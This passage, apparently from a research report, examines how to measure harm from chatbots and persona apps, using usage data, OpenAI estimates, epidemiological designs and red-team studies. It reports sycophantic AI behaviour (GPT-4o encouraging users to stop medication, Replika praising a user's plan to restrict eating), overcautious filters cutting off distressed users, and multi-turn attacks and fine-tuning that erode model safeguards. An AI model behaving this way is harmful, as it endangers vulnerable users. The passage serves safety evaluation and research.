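The databases are especially poor at capturing harm that builds up slowly. The man in the earlier example, who talked to an assistant for 200 nights and stopped phoning his friends, has suffered a real loss. But it didn't happen on any particular day, so it isn't an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, and no newspaper would report it. For the same reason, Jiao and colleagues warn that dependence and subtle persuasion are probably more common among children than their figures suggest. They coded 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use, a quarter of the number for sexualization, but caution against concluding that sexualization is the bigger problem.

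This could lead evaluators to underestimate harm from persona apps in particular, since their makers design them for long relationships. It could equally hide harm from ChatGPT, because far more people might be losing a little sleep or a few friendships through using it. For such private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend user surveys and data from the companies.

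## How many people use each kind of system, and what rates of harm follow

ChatGPT features in 14 of the 19 deaths linked to chatbots, but it also has far more users than any persona app. Comparing the risk per user requires dividing harm by exposure for each kind of product. No single source measures exposure for every kind of system, so researchers estimate it from four kinds of data.

| Data | What it counts | What it misses |
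|---|---|---|
| App stores | Downloads, spending and estimated users | Websites, most Android use in China, advertising income |
| Web traffic | Visits and visitors | Mobile apps, and what people talk about |
| Model traffic | Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes | Models that companies run on their own servers, and the number of people |
| Company disclosures | Users or messages, in categories the company chose | Other companies, and anything the company keeps private |

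### Apps, money and visits

Counting apps is the crudest way to measure use, because an app with 50 users counts as much as Character.AI. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, found 337 companion apps earning money in 2025 and 214 romantic or sexual ones in 2026. The later count covers a narrower category, so the lower number doesn't mean the market shrank.

Spending gives a better idea of size. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) reports estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Companion apps earned $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 8% of the $1.9 billion earned by all generative AI apps. ChatGPT alone earned nearly $1.3 billion, and its mobile users approached one billion in March. But an app that charges for romance can earn a lot from a few people, and Ma notes that companion revenue is growing much faster than the number of users. Companion revenue is also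 spread across many small companies, so testing the five biggest companion apps would cover less of the market than testing the five biggest assistants.

The assistants' lead is even larger in downloads. All ten of the most downloaded generative AI apps of 2025 were assistants, according to Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026). Character.AI and a rival called PolyBuzz also had strong downloads, though growth in companion apps seemed to be slowing. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026), a summary of the same data, attributes the remaining 20% of AI downloads to a "long tail" of startups. That breakdown covers only each year's top 25 apps, so the app that the 15-year-old girl uses may be too small to be counted.

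Web traffic data include sites that have no app. Synaptic's *Market overviews* lists 195 million for Character.AI in February 2026, 97 million for the role-play site JanitorAI and 49 million for PolyBuzz. These figures are probably monthly visits. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* makes a more careful comparison, using web data from January to March 2025 for 110 platforms, including seven general-purpose assistants. It estimates that the assistants received between 33.9% and 86% of all visits for companionship.

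The range is so wide because web data record that someone visited ChatGPT but not what they did there, so the researchers had to assume what share of assistant use is for companionship. Their percentages imply that the seven assistants together had about 15 times as many visits as the companion platforms. If 3.4% of the assistant visits were for companionship, the assistants had about half as many companionship visits as the companion platforms, or 34% of all companionship visits. If 39.8% were for companionship, the assistants had about six times as many, or 86% of the total.

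The 3.4% comes from Anthropic's analysis of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, of which 2.9% were emotional and fewer than 0.5% were companionship or role-play. The 39.8% comes from the roughly 327 participants in an OpenAI trial who could talk about anything. The trial asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. That figure includes small talk, so a chat about football counts as companionship. The researchers applied each percentage to all seven assistants, although people may use Claude and ChatGPT differently.

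The appendix gives the 39.8% figure both for small talk alone and for small talk, emotional support and role-play combined. If it is for small talk alone, the three add up to about 64%, and the top of the range rises from 86% to 91%.

The same method probably explains another surprising result, that companionship sessions on assistants last only 46 seconds to 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with six minutes on platforms that mix companionship with other uses. Those times are 17.3% and 39.8% of the same four and a half minutes, and 17.3% is the trial's figure for emotional support, so they seem to be the average session multiplied by the share of use. But someone who asks ChatGPT for comfort doesn't have a shorter session because most other people use it for something else.

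Web data are also unreliable about age. Almost 39% of users of the mixed-use and romantic platforms appear to be 18 to 24, but the researchers suspect that many are younger. They cite Ofcom, the British media regulator, which found that a third of children had claimed to be adults on social media. The girl could easily be counted in these data as an 18-year-old.

### Role-play on open-weight models

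None of these figures shows which model a product uses. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) examines model use through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from developers and individuals to more than 300 models. OpenRouter staff wrote the study with a16z, a venture capital firm. It found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on the service.

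Closed models handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, which leaves about 58% for open-weight models. Open-weight models had only recently taken the lead, since the closed share was about 70% in May 2025. The 58% is more relevant to the first view than the 52%, which isn't open-weight models' share of role-play, because it comes closer to showing what evaluators miss if they test role-play only on closed models.

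The role-play figure is still uncertain. OpenRouter identified role-play by running a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. People who want privacy for sexual or distressing chats are probably less likely to agree. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a persona app, that text is likely to include the persona's description, so a conversation could count as role-play even if the user was asking for help with homework. The category also combines role-playing games with virtual companionship.

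Token counts also give too much weight to long conversations. A model usually rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the hundredth request contains about 20,000, and the 100 exchanges use about a million in total. A hundred people who each have one exchange use 20,000 tokens altogether. One person who role-plays for 100 exchanges would therefore count about 50 times as much as those hundred people combined. This weighting may be useful for studying harm that builds up with use, but it can't show how many people are at risk.

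OpenRouter also has no data on models that people run themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that this affects small models most, because people host those most often. If the maker of the girl's app runs its fine-tuned Llama on a rented server, none of her messages would appear in the study, although her app is the kind that supporters of the first view worry about. The data also exclude ChatGPT's own app and Meta's characters.

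The study shows that role-play is a major use of open-weight models, at least among OpenRouter's customers. An evaluator who tests those models only for hacking or weapons knowledge ignores one of their main uses. The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they couldn't have found out whether the role-play hurts anyone.

### A rough estimate of the untested share

These data allow a rough estimate of *u*, the share of use on systems outside the sampling frame, if persona apps stand in for untested systems. The scan of 110 platforms found about 29 million monthly visitors to romantic and sexual platforms and 13 million to mixed-use ones. The total is 42 million, although anyone who visited both kinds is counted twice. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If these were the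 only AI products, the persona platforms would have about 5% of users.

For 5% of users to account for half of all harm, their rate of harm would have to be 19 times that of the other 95%. The table shows the same calculation for other ways of measuring the share.

| How to measure the share | Persona apps' share | Rate of harm needed to cause half the total, compared with assistants |
|---|---|---|
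| Users of ChatGPT and persona platforms | About 5% | 19 times as high |
| Spending on generative AI apps | About 8% | 12 times as high |
| Visits for companionship, if 39.8% of assistant use counts | 14% | 6 times as high |
| Visits for companionship, if 3.4% of assistant use counts | 66% | Half as high |

The right row depends on the harm. Anyone who asks an assistant about medicine can get dangerous advice, so all use of assistants is relevant to that harm. But if a harm arises only when people treat a chatbot as a friend, using an assistant for homework or spreadsheets should not count as exposure. The persona platforms could then cause half of that harm even if each visit were only half as risky as a companionship visit to an assistant. People who count exposure differently could therefore both quote this scan accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

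Some persona apps run on closed models or on models their makers trained from scratch, so the claim that the harm comes from fine-tuned open-weight persona apps concerns a smaller share of users than persona apps have overall. These data don't show how much smaller.

Some people use several products, but the undercoverage formula assumes that each person belongs to only one of its two groups. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in September and October 2025, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week* reports usage of 59% for ChatGPT, 23% for Gemini and 20% for Meta AI. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some teenagers use more than one. A girl who role-plays on one app and does her homework on ChatGPT belongs to both groups. Counting hours or conversations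 instead of people would avoid this problem.

Time spent might also show whether persona apps have unusually heavy users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that people spend about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. In the scan of companion platforms, visitors to mixed-use platforms came 16 times a month for about six minutes each time, or about 96 minutes a month. On these averages, companion users spend no more time than ChatGPT users. But the scan mostly left out mobile apps, where people may spend much longer, and an average can hide a small group who talk to a character for many hours.

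### What OpenAI's estimates measure

OpenAI can see both how many people use ChatGPT and what they write. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one group, so the numbers can't be added.

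These are estimates of how many users need help. Many of the 1.2 million would have been thinking about suicide even if ChatGPT had never existed. A far higher share of callers to a crisis line are suicidal, but that doesn't show that crisis lines are dangerous. To measure harm, OpenAI would have to know how many people got worse because of ChatGPT's replies.

Some people who use ChatGPT for therapy feel that it helped them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) classified posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that 20% of those about using it for therapy told a personal story of positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People who are pleased with ChatGPT may be more likely to post there, and someone can feel better while becoming more isolated, so these posts don't show whether it does more good than harm. But they do make it unreasonable to assume that every distressed user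 was harmed.

The estimates of need are also uncertain. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the dangerous conversations. Suppose, for example, that one user in 1,000 is planning suicide. Software that detects 90% of these users but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag 0.19% of all users, and just over half of those flags would be false alarms.

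OpenAI's test results are also easy to misuse. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. This figure appears to come from an automated test in which 91% of the new model's replies complied with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for that test and warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use. There is therefore no sound basis for multiplying 1.2 million people by 9% to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people a week. OpenAI estimates that inadequate replies in real conversations about self-harm and suicide fell by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate.

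OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new estimate of suicidal planning. Applying the old percentage gives 1.35 million people a week. This assumes that the users and the detection software had not changed, and OpenAI had already cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable.

OpenAI's more recent figures about teenagers are more reassuring but less useful for finding harm. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week, but the same teenagers could also be confiding in it that week. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that under 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI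 says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average doesn't rule out a badly affected minority. If 98% of teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent three hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

To compare ChatGPT with Character.AI, a researcher would need the same measurements from both companies, made with the same software and definitions. A regulator that can demand answers from companies, as Australia's did about safeguards, might be able to get these measurements.

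### Dividing reports by users

Suppose a database has 60 reports of serious harm from an assistant with 800 million users and 15 from a persona app with 20 million.

| | Reports | Users | Reports per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 60 | 800 million | 0.075 |
| Persona app | 15 | 20 million | 0.75 |

The persona app has ten times the assistant's rate of reports, even though the assistant has four times as many reports in total. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in rates, since with counts of this size the 95% range for their ratio is about 6 to 18.

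Differences in reporting could explain the entire gap between the two rates. The number of reports is the number of people harmed multiplied by the share of cases that are reported. If people report one in ten cases involving the persona app but only one in 100 involving the assistant, the app has harmed 150 people and the assistant 6,000. Both rates are then 7.5 per million.

A tenfold difference in reporting is plausible. A mother who finds hundreds of romantic messages from a fictional character on her son's phone will probably suspect at once that they harmed him. If she finds ChatGPT, she may assume he was using it for school. The bias could also run the other way, because harm from obscure apps is easier to miss. If people report the app's cases a tenth as often as the assistant's, the app's true rate of harm is 100 times the assistant's. The same 75 reports are therefore consistent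 with equal danger or with a hundredfold difference, depending on what one assumes about reporting.

There is even less data on real deaths. Two of the 19 cases involve Character.AI, which has about 20 million monthly users, and 14 involve ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has 800 million users, the number of deaths per user is almost six times as high for Character.AI. But with only two Character.AI deaths, the 95% range for that ratio runs from less than 1 to about 25, and that range doesn't account for differences in reporting. The calculation also divides deaths from several years by the number of users at one time, although both products' audiences were changing.

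The user numbers are not fully comparable either. Fortune (2026) gives an estimate of 810 million *monthly* ChatGPT users in late 2025, barely more than the 800 million *weekly* users OpenAI announced in October. The monthly number should be clearly higher, because it also includes the many people who use ChatGPT less than once a week. Still, an error of 20% or 30% in the number of users would matter much less than a tenfold error in reporting.

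### Studies that could find the rates

Epidemiologists can measure harm without depending on who chooses to report it. In a cohort study, they recruit people before any harm has occurred, record what those people use, and follow them to see who is harmed. Everyone answers the same questions, so whether a case is counted doesn't depend on whether it is newsworthy.

Cohort studies must be very large to detect rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one and five people harmed in every 10,000, a study would need about 29,000 people in each group. For a more common harm, such as serious sleep loss affecting 2% of one group and 4% of the other, about 1,100 in each would be enough. Cohort studies are therefore a realistic way to study the slow harms that incident databases miss, but using them to study deaths would be very expensive.

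A cohort study also assumes that the groups are alike in every relevant way except the product. They probably aren't, because lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion app. Researchers can compare people who were equally lonely at the start, but only if they recruit participants before the participants begin using the app. They also have to keep track of participants, since those who drop out may be doing the worst.

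The closest thing to a cohort study of chatbots is probably research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues that linked ChatGPT conversations to repeated surveys of the same users. The OpenAI trial behind the 39.8% figure also randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation and to voice or text. Random assignment keeps the results from being skewed by lonely people choosing differently. But if one person in 10,000 came to serious harm each year, a four-week trial of 981 people would have less than a 1% chance of including even one case. The trial also used only ChatGPT, so it can't be used to compare assistants with persona apps.

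Case-control studies are much cheaper for rare harms, because they start with people who have already been harmed. Researchers might compare 200 teenagers treated in hospital for self-harm with 200 similar teenagers from the same area who had not been. If 20 of the patients and 10 of the others had used persona apps, the odds of having used one would be 2.1 times as high among the patients. When a harm is rare, this odds ratio is close to the rate of harm among users divided by the rate among non-users. Researchers could do the same for ChatGPT and compare the results.

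This design gives relative rates, so the number of people harmed has to come from another source. It also requires a comparison group from the same population as the patients. If researchers recruited the other 200 through a school computer club, chatbot use would be unusually high among them and the apps would look safer than they are. A teenager who has been asked repeatedly why she hurt herself may also recall her conversations in more detail than one who hasn't. Phone records would reduce this bias and show whether she started using the app before or after she first became distressed. The order matters because distress could as easily lead to heavy use as result from it.

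Capture-recapture takes existing lists of cases and estimates how many are on none of them. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the lake must contain many more fish. With two lists of people harmed by chatbots, the estimate is

total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Suppose a search of news reports finds 40 cases, a search of hospital records finds 30, and 12 cases appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100 cases, and the two searches together found 58 of them. Researchers could do this separately for persona apps and assistants to estimate how much reporting differs between them.

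The formula works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The existing incident databases fall far short of this condition, because they all draw on news, and lawsuits attract news coverage. If this connection between the lists raised the overlap from 12 to 24 cases, the estimate would fall to 50, half the true number. Hospital and news records would be better, although a dramatic case is more likely to appear in both. The method also can't count people who had no chance of appearing on either list, such as a man who quietly lost his friends.

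### Asking users to report harm

All three designs also require someone to decide in advance which harm to look for. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find harms that nobody has thought of. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience at any time. The organisation running the scheme would look for patterns across the reports and act on any serious ones. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme like this is in mainstream use for AI.

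Unlike an incident database, a reporting scheme would collect people's experiences with one system, most of them too ordinary for the news. A report could describe a single reply or several weeks of conversation. Relatives could also submit reports, which matters because someone who is in love with a character may be unlikely to complain about it. The scheme could therefore pick up harms that develop gradually and can't be tied to a specific date.

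Their main model is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. Analysts look for side effects that are unusually common after a particular vaccine. Doctors first discussed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination as a general problem, but later analysis of the reports found that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Combined reports about a persona app might similarly reveal a problem that affects only teenagers, or only one type of character.

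Something similar has happened informally with ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after they began. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts served as a crude way to combine reports. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of using ChatGPT, but their posts brought no comparable response. Delusions are harder to fix than a bad update, but they also don't fit as easily into a screenshot that people would share, and Dai and colleagues warn that social media mostly reveals problems that spread easily.

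A formal scheme would still depend on who decides to report. Different groups report different problems at different rates, and a campaign could flood the scheme with complaints. Calculating a rate would also require a count of users, which has all the problems described above.

Drug-safety analysts partly solve this problem by comparing the kinds of complaint each product receives. Suppose 40 of 200 reports about a persona app (20%) concern self-harm, compared with 100 of 5,000 (2%) about an assistant. If the app's users are ten times as likely to report every kind of problem, these percentages don't change, so this kind of reporting bias can't explain the difference. The calculation also doesn't require the number of users. But it can mislead, because people also complain about an assistant's wrong answers and broken code, which lowers its share of self-harm reports without making it safer.

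A company that runs the scheme itself can check reports against its own records and fix the product quickly, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside organisation running it has to persuade the company to act and may run out of money, as Dai and colleagues note of other independent audits. For small persona apps, a public body that accepts reports about any product seems the only realistic choice, since a company with three employees is unlikely to set up its own scheme.

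Such a body could also estimate how much reporting differs between products. It could ask random samples of persona-app and assistant users whether a chatbot had harmed them and whether they had told anyone. This would work for common harms such as lost sleep, but not for a harm that affects 7.5 people in a million, because a survey of 100,000 users would include, on average, fewer than one of them. For deaths, coroners could routinely record which chatbots the person had been using, whether or not the family suspected that one had played a part.

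## Whether a test of a model predicts how a product built on it behaves

Without reliable rates of harm, evaluators have to compare systems by their unsafe-response rates, and most of those rates come from tests of models. These tests would still be a good guide to apps if safe models usually made safe apps. Researchers have now tested enough apps directly to check whether that is true.

### Sixteen character platforms and ten general models

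Wei and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 16 platforms where people chat with characters that other users have written. The platforms they took from a traffic ranking ranged from Character.AI, with over 100 million visits a month, to Botify AI, with about half a million. On each platform, they chose 100 of the most popular characters and another 100 at random from the list the platform shows by default.

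Their 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark that covers 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, bigotry and false beliefs. They chose its harder questions, which are better at exposing weaknesses. They split the questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave one list to each of a platform's 100 popular characters, so together those characters answered all 5,000. They then reshuffled the questions and did the same with the platform's other 100 characters. In total, 3,200 characters answered 160,000 questions. An AI model called MD-Judge rated every answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The researchers did not count adult content against a character if the platform allowed that character to produce it.

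On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, averaged 17.7%. Even the safest platform, LoveScape, gave unsafe answers to just under 39% of the questions, while every general-purpose model was below 25%.

Popular characters did worse than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, by up to about 10 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason not to adopt those measures. But few people choose a character for its answers about fraud. Users may instead like villains and secret lovers, who also tend to give less safe answers. Either way, testing a random sample of characters will probably make these platforms look a little safer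 than they are for most users.

### How far to trust the 65.1%

Wei and colleagues labelled 500 answers themselves, and MD-Judge's labels matched theirs on 85.2%. Their published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 42 of the 224 answers they considered safe, or 19%, and missed 32 of the 276 they considered unsafe. If the platforms were as safe as the general models, MD-Judge would have to wrongly flag about 60% of the characters' safe answers to produce a score of 65.1%. The judge's errors could change the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

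More seriously, a person and a judge can agree that an answer is unsafe even though it harms nobody. If a user asks a chatbot playing a pirate captain what he thinks of foreigners, and he replies abusively, the benchmark would count this as bigotry, but the user may have wanted a convincing pirate. Wei and colleagues accept that fiction needs unpleasant characters. The general models scored close to zero for unfair representation and for false beliefs, while the typical platform scored about 60%, and some of that difference is probably storytelling. Fiction is a weaker excuse for answers about illegal activities, where the typical platform scored about 80%, because workable criminal advice is just as useful when a fictional character gives it.

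Automated judges can mistake fiction for real harm. *AICompanionBench*, by Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, uses real Replika conversations to test how well AI models detect harm, so it doesn't show how safe Replika is. The models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the 465 conversations that the human annotator considered harmless. In one of these, the user and Replika were acting out a kidnapping, and some models classified it as physical aggression.

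Those error rates would probably be lower for ordinary chats, because the researchers selected conversations that at least four of the tested models had flagged as unsafe. Their labels also don't show how many people were harmed, because about 48% of the conversations are in the sexual behaviour category, whose instructions include conversations that the user enjoyed.

The test questions also differ from normal use. Most people don't open a chat with a fictional character by asking about computer crime, so 65.1% is not the share of ordinary conversations that produce unsafe answers. Wei and colleagues also asked each character every question twice in a row and judged both answers together, partly because some characters always open with the same fixed line. This gave each character two chances to give an unsafe answer, so the comparison with general models is fair only if they also had two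 chances.

Refusals are another doubtful measure. They made up a smaller share of the characters' safe answers than of most general models' safe answers. Wei and colleagues infer from this that the platforms lack a mechanism for refusing. But they identified refusals mainly by stock phrases such as "As an AI", which a character has good reason to avoid. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 also rarely refused, yet they gave unsafe answers to fewer than 25% of the questions.

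None of these problems seems big enough to reverse the result. An evaluator who assumed that a typical character platform is about as safe as a typical general model would almost certainly be wrong. The cause of the difference is much less clear.

### Separating the causes

Wei and colleagues chose the ten general models because they are popular, and don't claim that the platforms run on them. A platform could therefore score worse because it started with a less safe model, its maker fine-tuned the model, the model was playing a character, or the app had weak filters. The argument for testing fine-tuned persona apps depends on the cause being the fine-tuning or the character, and this study can't distinguish those from the other two explanations.

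Cruel, vain and corrupt characters scored about 13 percentage points above the average for their platform, while humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones scored about 10 points below it. Subtracting 10 points from the average of 65% leaves 55%, still three times the rate for the general models. A character's personality therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the platforms and the general models. The rest could come from fine-tuning, a general instruction to stay in character, missing filters or the choice of base model.

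A fairly simple experiment could separate these causes. An evaluator would take one base model and make a fine-tuned copy of it, then test both with and without a character description. All four versions would answer the same questions, and the same judge would grade them. The results might look like this invented example, which gives the unsafe-response rate for each version:

| | No character | With a character description |
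|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned model | 30% | 65% |

Here, the character description adds 15 points by itself and fine-tuning adds 20. If the effects were additive, the version with both would score 45%. It scores 65%, so the other 20 points come from the combination, perhaps because fine-tuning makes the model follow the description more closely. An evaluator who tested the description and the fine-tuning separately would miss this. Repeating the test with the app's filters switched on would show how much of the increase they prevent. An app's maker has everything it needs to run this experiment, and outsiders could do most of it with an open-weight model and public role-play data.

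Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, came closest. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play 95 characters, using a public collection of role-play dialogue. The original model refused 98.46% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned versions refused 74.78% on average. The refusal rate fell most for villainous characters.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with ten characters on three base models. They also tried a safer training method, which identifies the riskier training examples and keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original model's. The table gives the average share of harmful requests each version refused across three benchmarks.

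| Base model | Original | After ordinary role-play fine-tuning | After the safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The three original models were within four points of one another. After the same role-play training, they were up to 18 points apart, and Llama had dropped from second place to last. Testing the original models would have given an app's maker little warning of this. The safer method kept most of the refusals, and the characters were about as convincing as before. Makers can therefore create good characters without such a large loss of safety, but the method can't help users of an app whose maker doesn't use it.

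This experiment fills in only part of the invented table. Zhao and colleagues did not report how safe the original models were with a character description but no fine-tuning. They also tested models rather than apps, so they had no filters to measure.

### Character descriptions without fine-tuning

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a character were at first more likely to answer harmful questions than the same models without one. They were also more likely to refuse harmless questions. As conversations got longer, they refused more of the harmful questions and behaved more like the models without a character. A test that stops after one question may therefore exaggerate the effect of giving a model a character, at least for requests of this kind.

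A description can also make a model safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that giving a model the role of a "Safety Monitor" raised refusals on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Whether playing a role makes a model less safe therefore depends on the role.

Whether a model's test results predict a product's behavior also depends on how the developer creates the product's character. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared characters created by written instructions with characters created by altering a model's internal activity while it runs. One conscientious, agreeable character was about as safe as the ordinary model when created by instructions, but the most dangerous of all the characters when created by the other method. Nearly all safety tests of characters have used written instructions. An evaluator who copies an app's character description into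 a model could misjudge the app's safety if its maker created the character another way.

### Harmless training data

Training a model to talk like a cartoon panda makes it more willing to answer harmful requests, and training on more ordinary material can do the same. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, on classifying text as positive or negative, and on computer code. The study treats this as a kind of forgetting, in which the model loses some of its earlier training in when to refuse as fine-tuning adjusts its parameters to fit the new examples.

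A small amount of training data may be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which training on about 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. Screening the data for toxic material would not catch such examples. The maker of the girl's app could therefore weaken her chatbot's safeguards without intending to or noticing, so the argument for testing persona apps doesn't depend on makers being greedy or reckless.

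But fine-tuning doesn't always reduce safety. *DataShield* (2026) scored harmless training examples by how much they were likely to weaken a model's safeguards. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than the originals. An app's use of a fine-tuned model is therefore a reason to test the app, but isn't enough to conclude that it is less safe.

In most of these studies, the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) instead compares fine-tuned models that other people published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with the models they were built from. Its main comparison covers nine versions of a small Llama model and five of a small Qwen model. These are closer to what an app's maker might download, but the researchers deliberately included some versions that their creators had intentionally made unsafe, so an average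 across the 14 would be a poor estimate for the models that apps use. The listed specialities include coding and cybersecurity, but not role-play.

The evidence from fine-tuning shows that an app isn't necessarily as safe as its base model. The results vary too much to give a standard correction, such as "add 20 points for a role-play app". To find out how safe a fine-tuned app is, someone has to test the app or at least the exact model it uses.

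### High-risk users on Replika

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* tested Replika, then repeated the method on Character.AI. The researchers invented nine users who might be at high risk. Eight of them were made up of one man and one woman for each of four conditions: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable description of each user, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users. Before each message went to Replika, an automated check scored whether it suited the person and the situation, and triggered a new version if it didn't.

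Each simulated user had a paid Replika account, with the companion set up as a girlfriend or boyfriend. They first talked for about 40 exchanges on subjects such as family and hobbies, so Replika, unlike the characters that Wei and colleagues tested, had some history to draw on. The user then went through nine risky scenarios, each lasting up to about 15 turns. Four concerned the user's own condition, and the other five, such as sharing financial details, were the same for every user. GPT-5 classified the replies as harmful or not, and agreed with the researchers on 86.8% of the 250 replies they checked by hand.

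Overall, 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful. That total seems to include the small talk at the beginning. Going by the published rates for each scenario, about 18% of the replies were harmful once the risky scenarios had started. The average also hides very large differences:

| Simulated users | Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
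| Eating disorder | Promising to restrict food | 56.2% |
| PTSD | Using alcohol or drugs to cope | 56.2% |
| All | Risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression | Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Depression | Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression | Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety | All four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

Most of these percentages come from about 32 replies each, so they are imprecise, but chance can't easily explain a difference between 20 harmful replies out of 32 and none.

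Replika's replies were rarely hostile. About 91% were supportive or mirrored the user's feelings, and only 1.4% set a boundary or rejected what the user wanted. When a user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing for a day, Replika praised her for taking responsibility and promised to support her plan "no matter what". The fifteen-year-old who has eaten nothing since Tuesday could easily get the same reply. An evaluator who tested Replika only with explicit statements about suicide would have missed this behavior and given it a perfect score.

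mpathic's clinicians found the same weakness on eating disorders in general models. Model-level tests may therefore be a fair guide to which subjects will cause trouble in an app, even if they can't predict how often. This is only a suggestion, because the two studies used different conversations and different definitions of harm.

The same simulated users received harmful replies 35.7% of the time on Character.AI, more than twice as often as on Replika. Both are persona apps, but testing one would not have predicted the other's rate of harmful replies. Neither app's underlying model was tested on these scenarios, so the results can't show whether the apps give harmful replies more often than the models they run on.

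### Apps that may be safer than their models

The evidence so far mostly suggests that apps are less safe than a test of a model would indicate. Steel and colleagues looked for the opposite effect in the big general-purpose assistants, where companies can add filters and other protections. In May and June 2026, they ran 420 long conversations in English and French. In each one, an AI model played a determined user trying to get harmful content, such as material encouraging a child to self-harm or inciting violence. The table shows how many of these attempts fully succeeded.

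| Company | Version for developers | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Google (Gemini) | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Not available | 3 of 60 (5%) |

With 60 conversations per system, the small differences for Gemini and Claude could easily be chance. ChatGPT's app looks safer than the developer version, but that may be because they use different models. Meta's filters clearly had a large effect, since they blocked 87% of its conversations, but there was no developer version for comparison. The audit makes it plausible that an app can be much safer than its model, but it doesn't include a clear case.

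Meta's result also shows how a good score can be misleading. The filters often blocked the conversation at a harmless opening message, before the simulated user had asked for anything dangerous. They stopped 10 of the 12 conversations about self-harm, usually before Meta AI could offer a crisis line. Such early blocking works well against someone trying to extract dangerous content, but a frightened teenager might experience it as another refusal to talk to her. Judd and colleagues criticised a model for withdrawing from users in much the same way. Because every simulated user in the audit was determined to get harmful content, the audit can't show how the filters treat people who need help.

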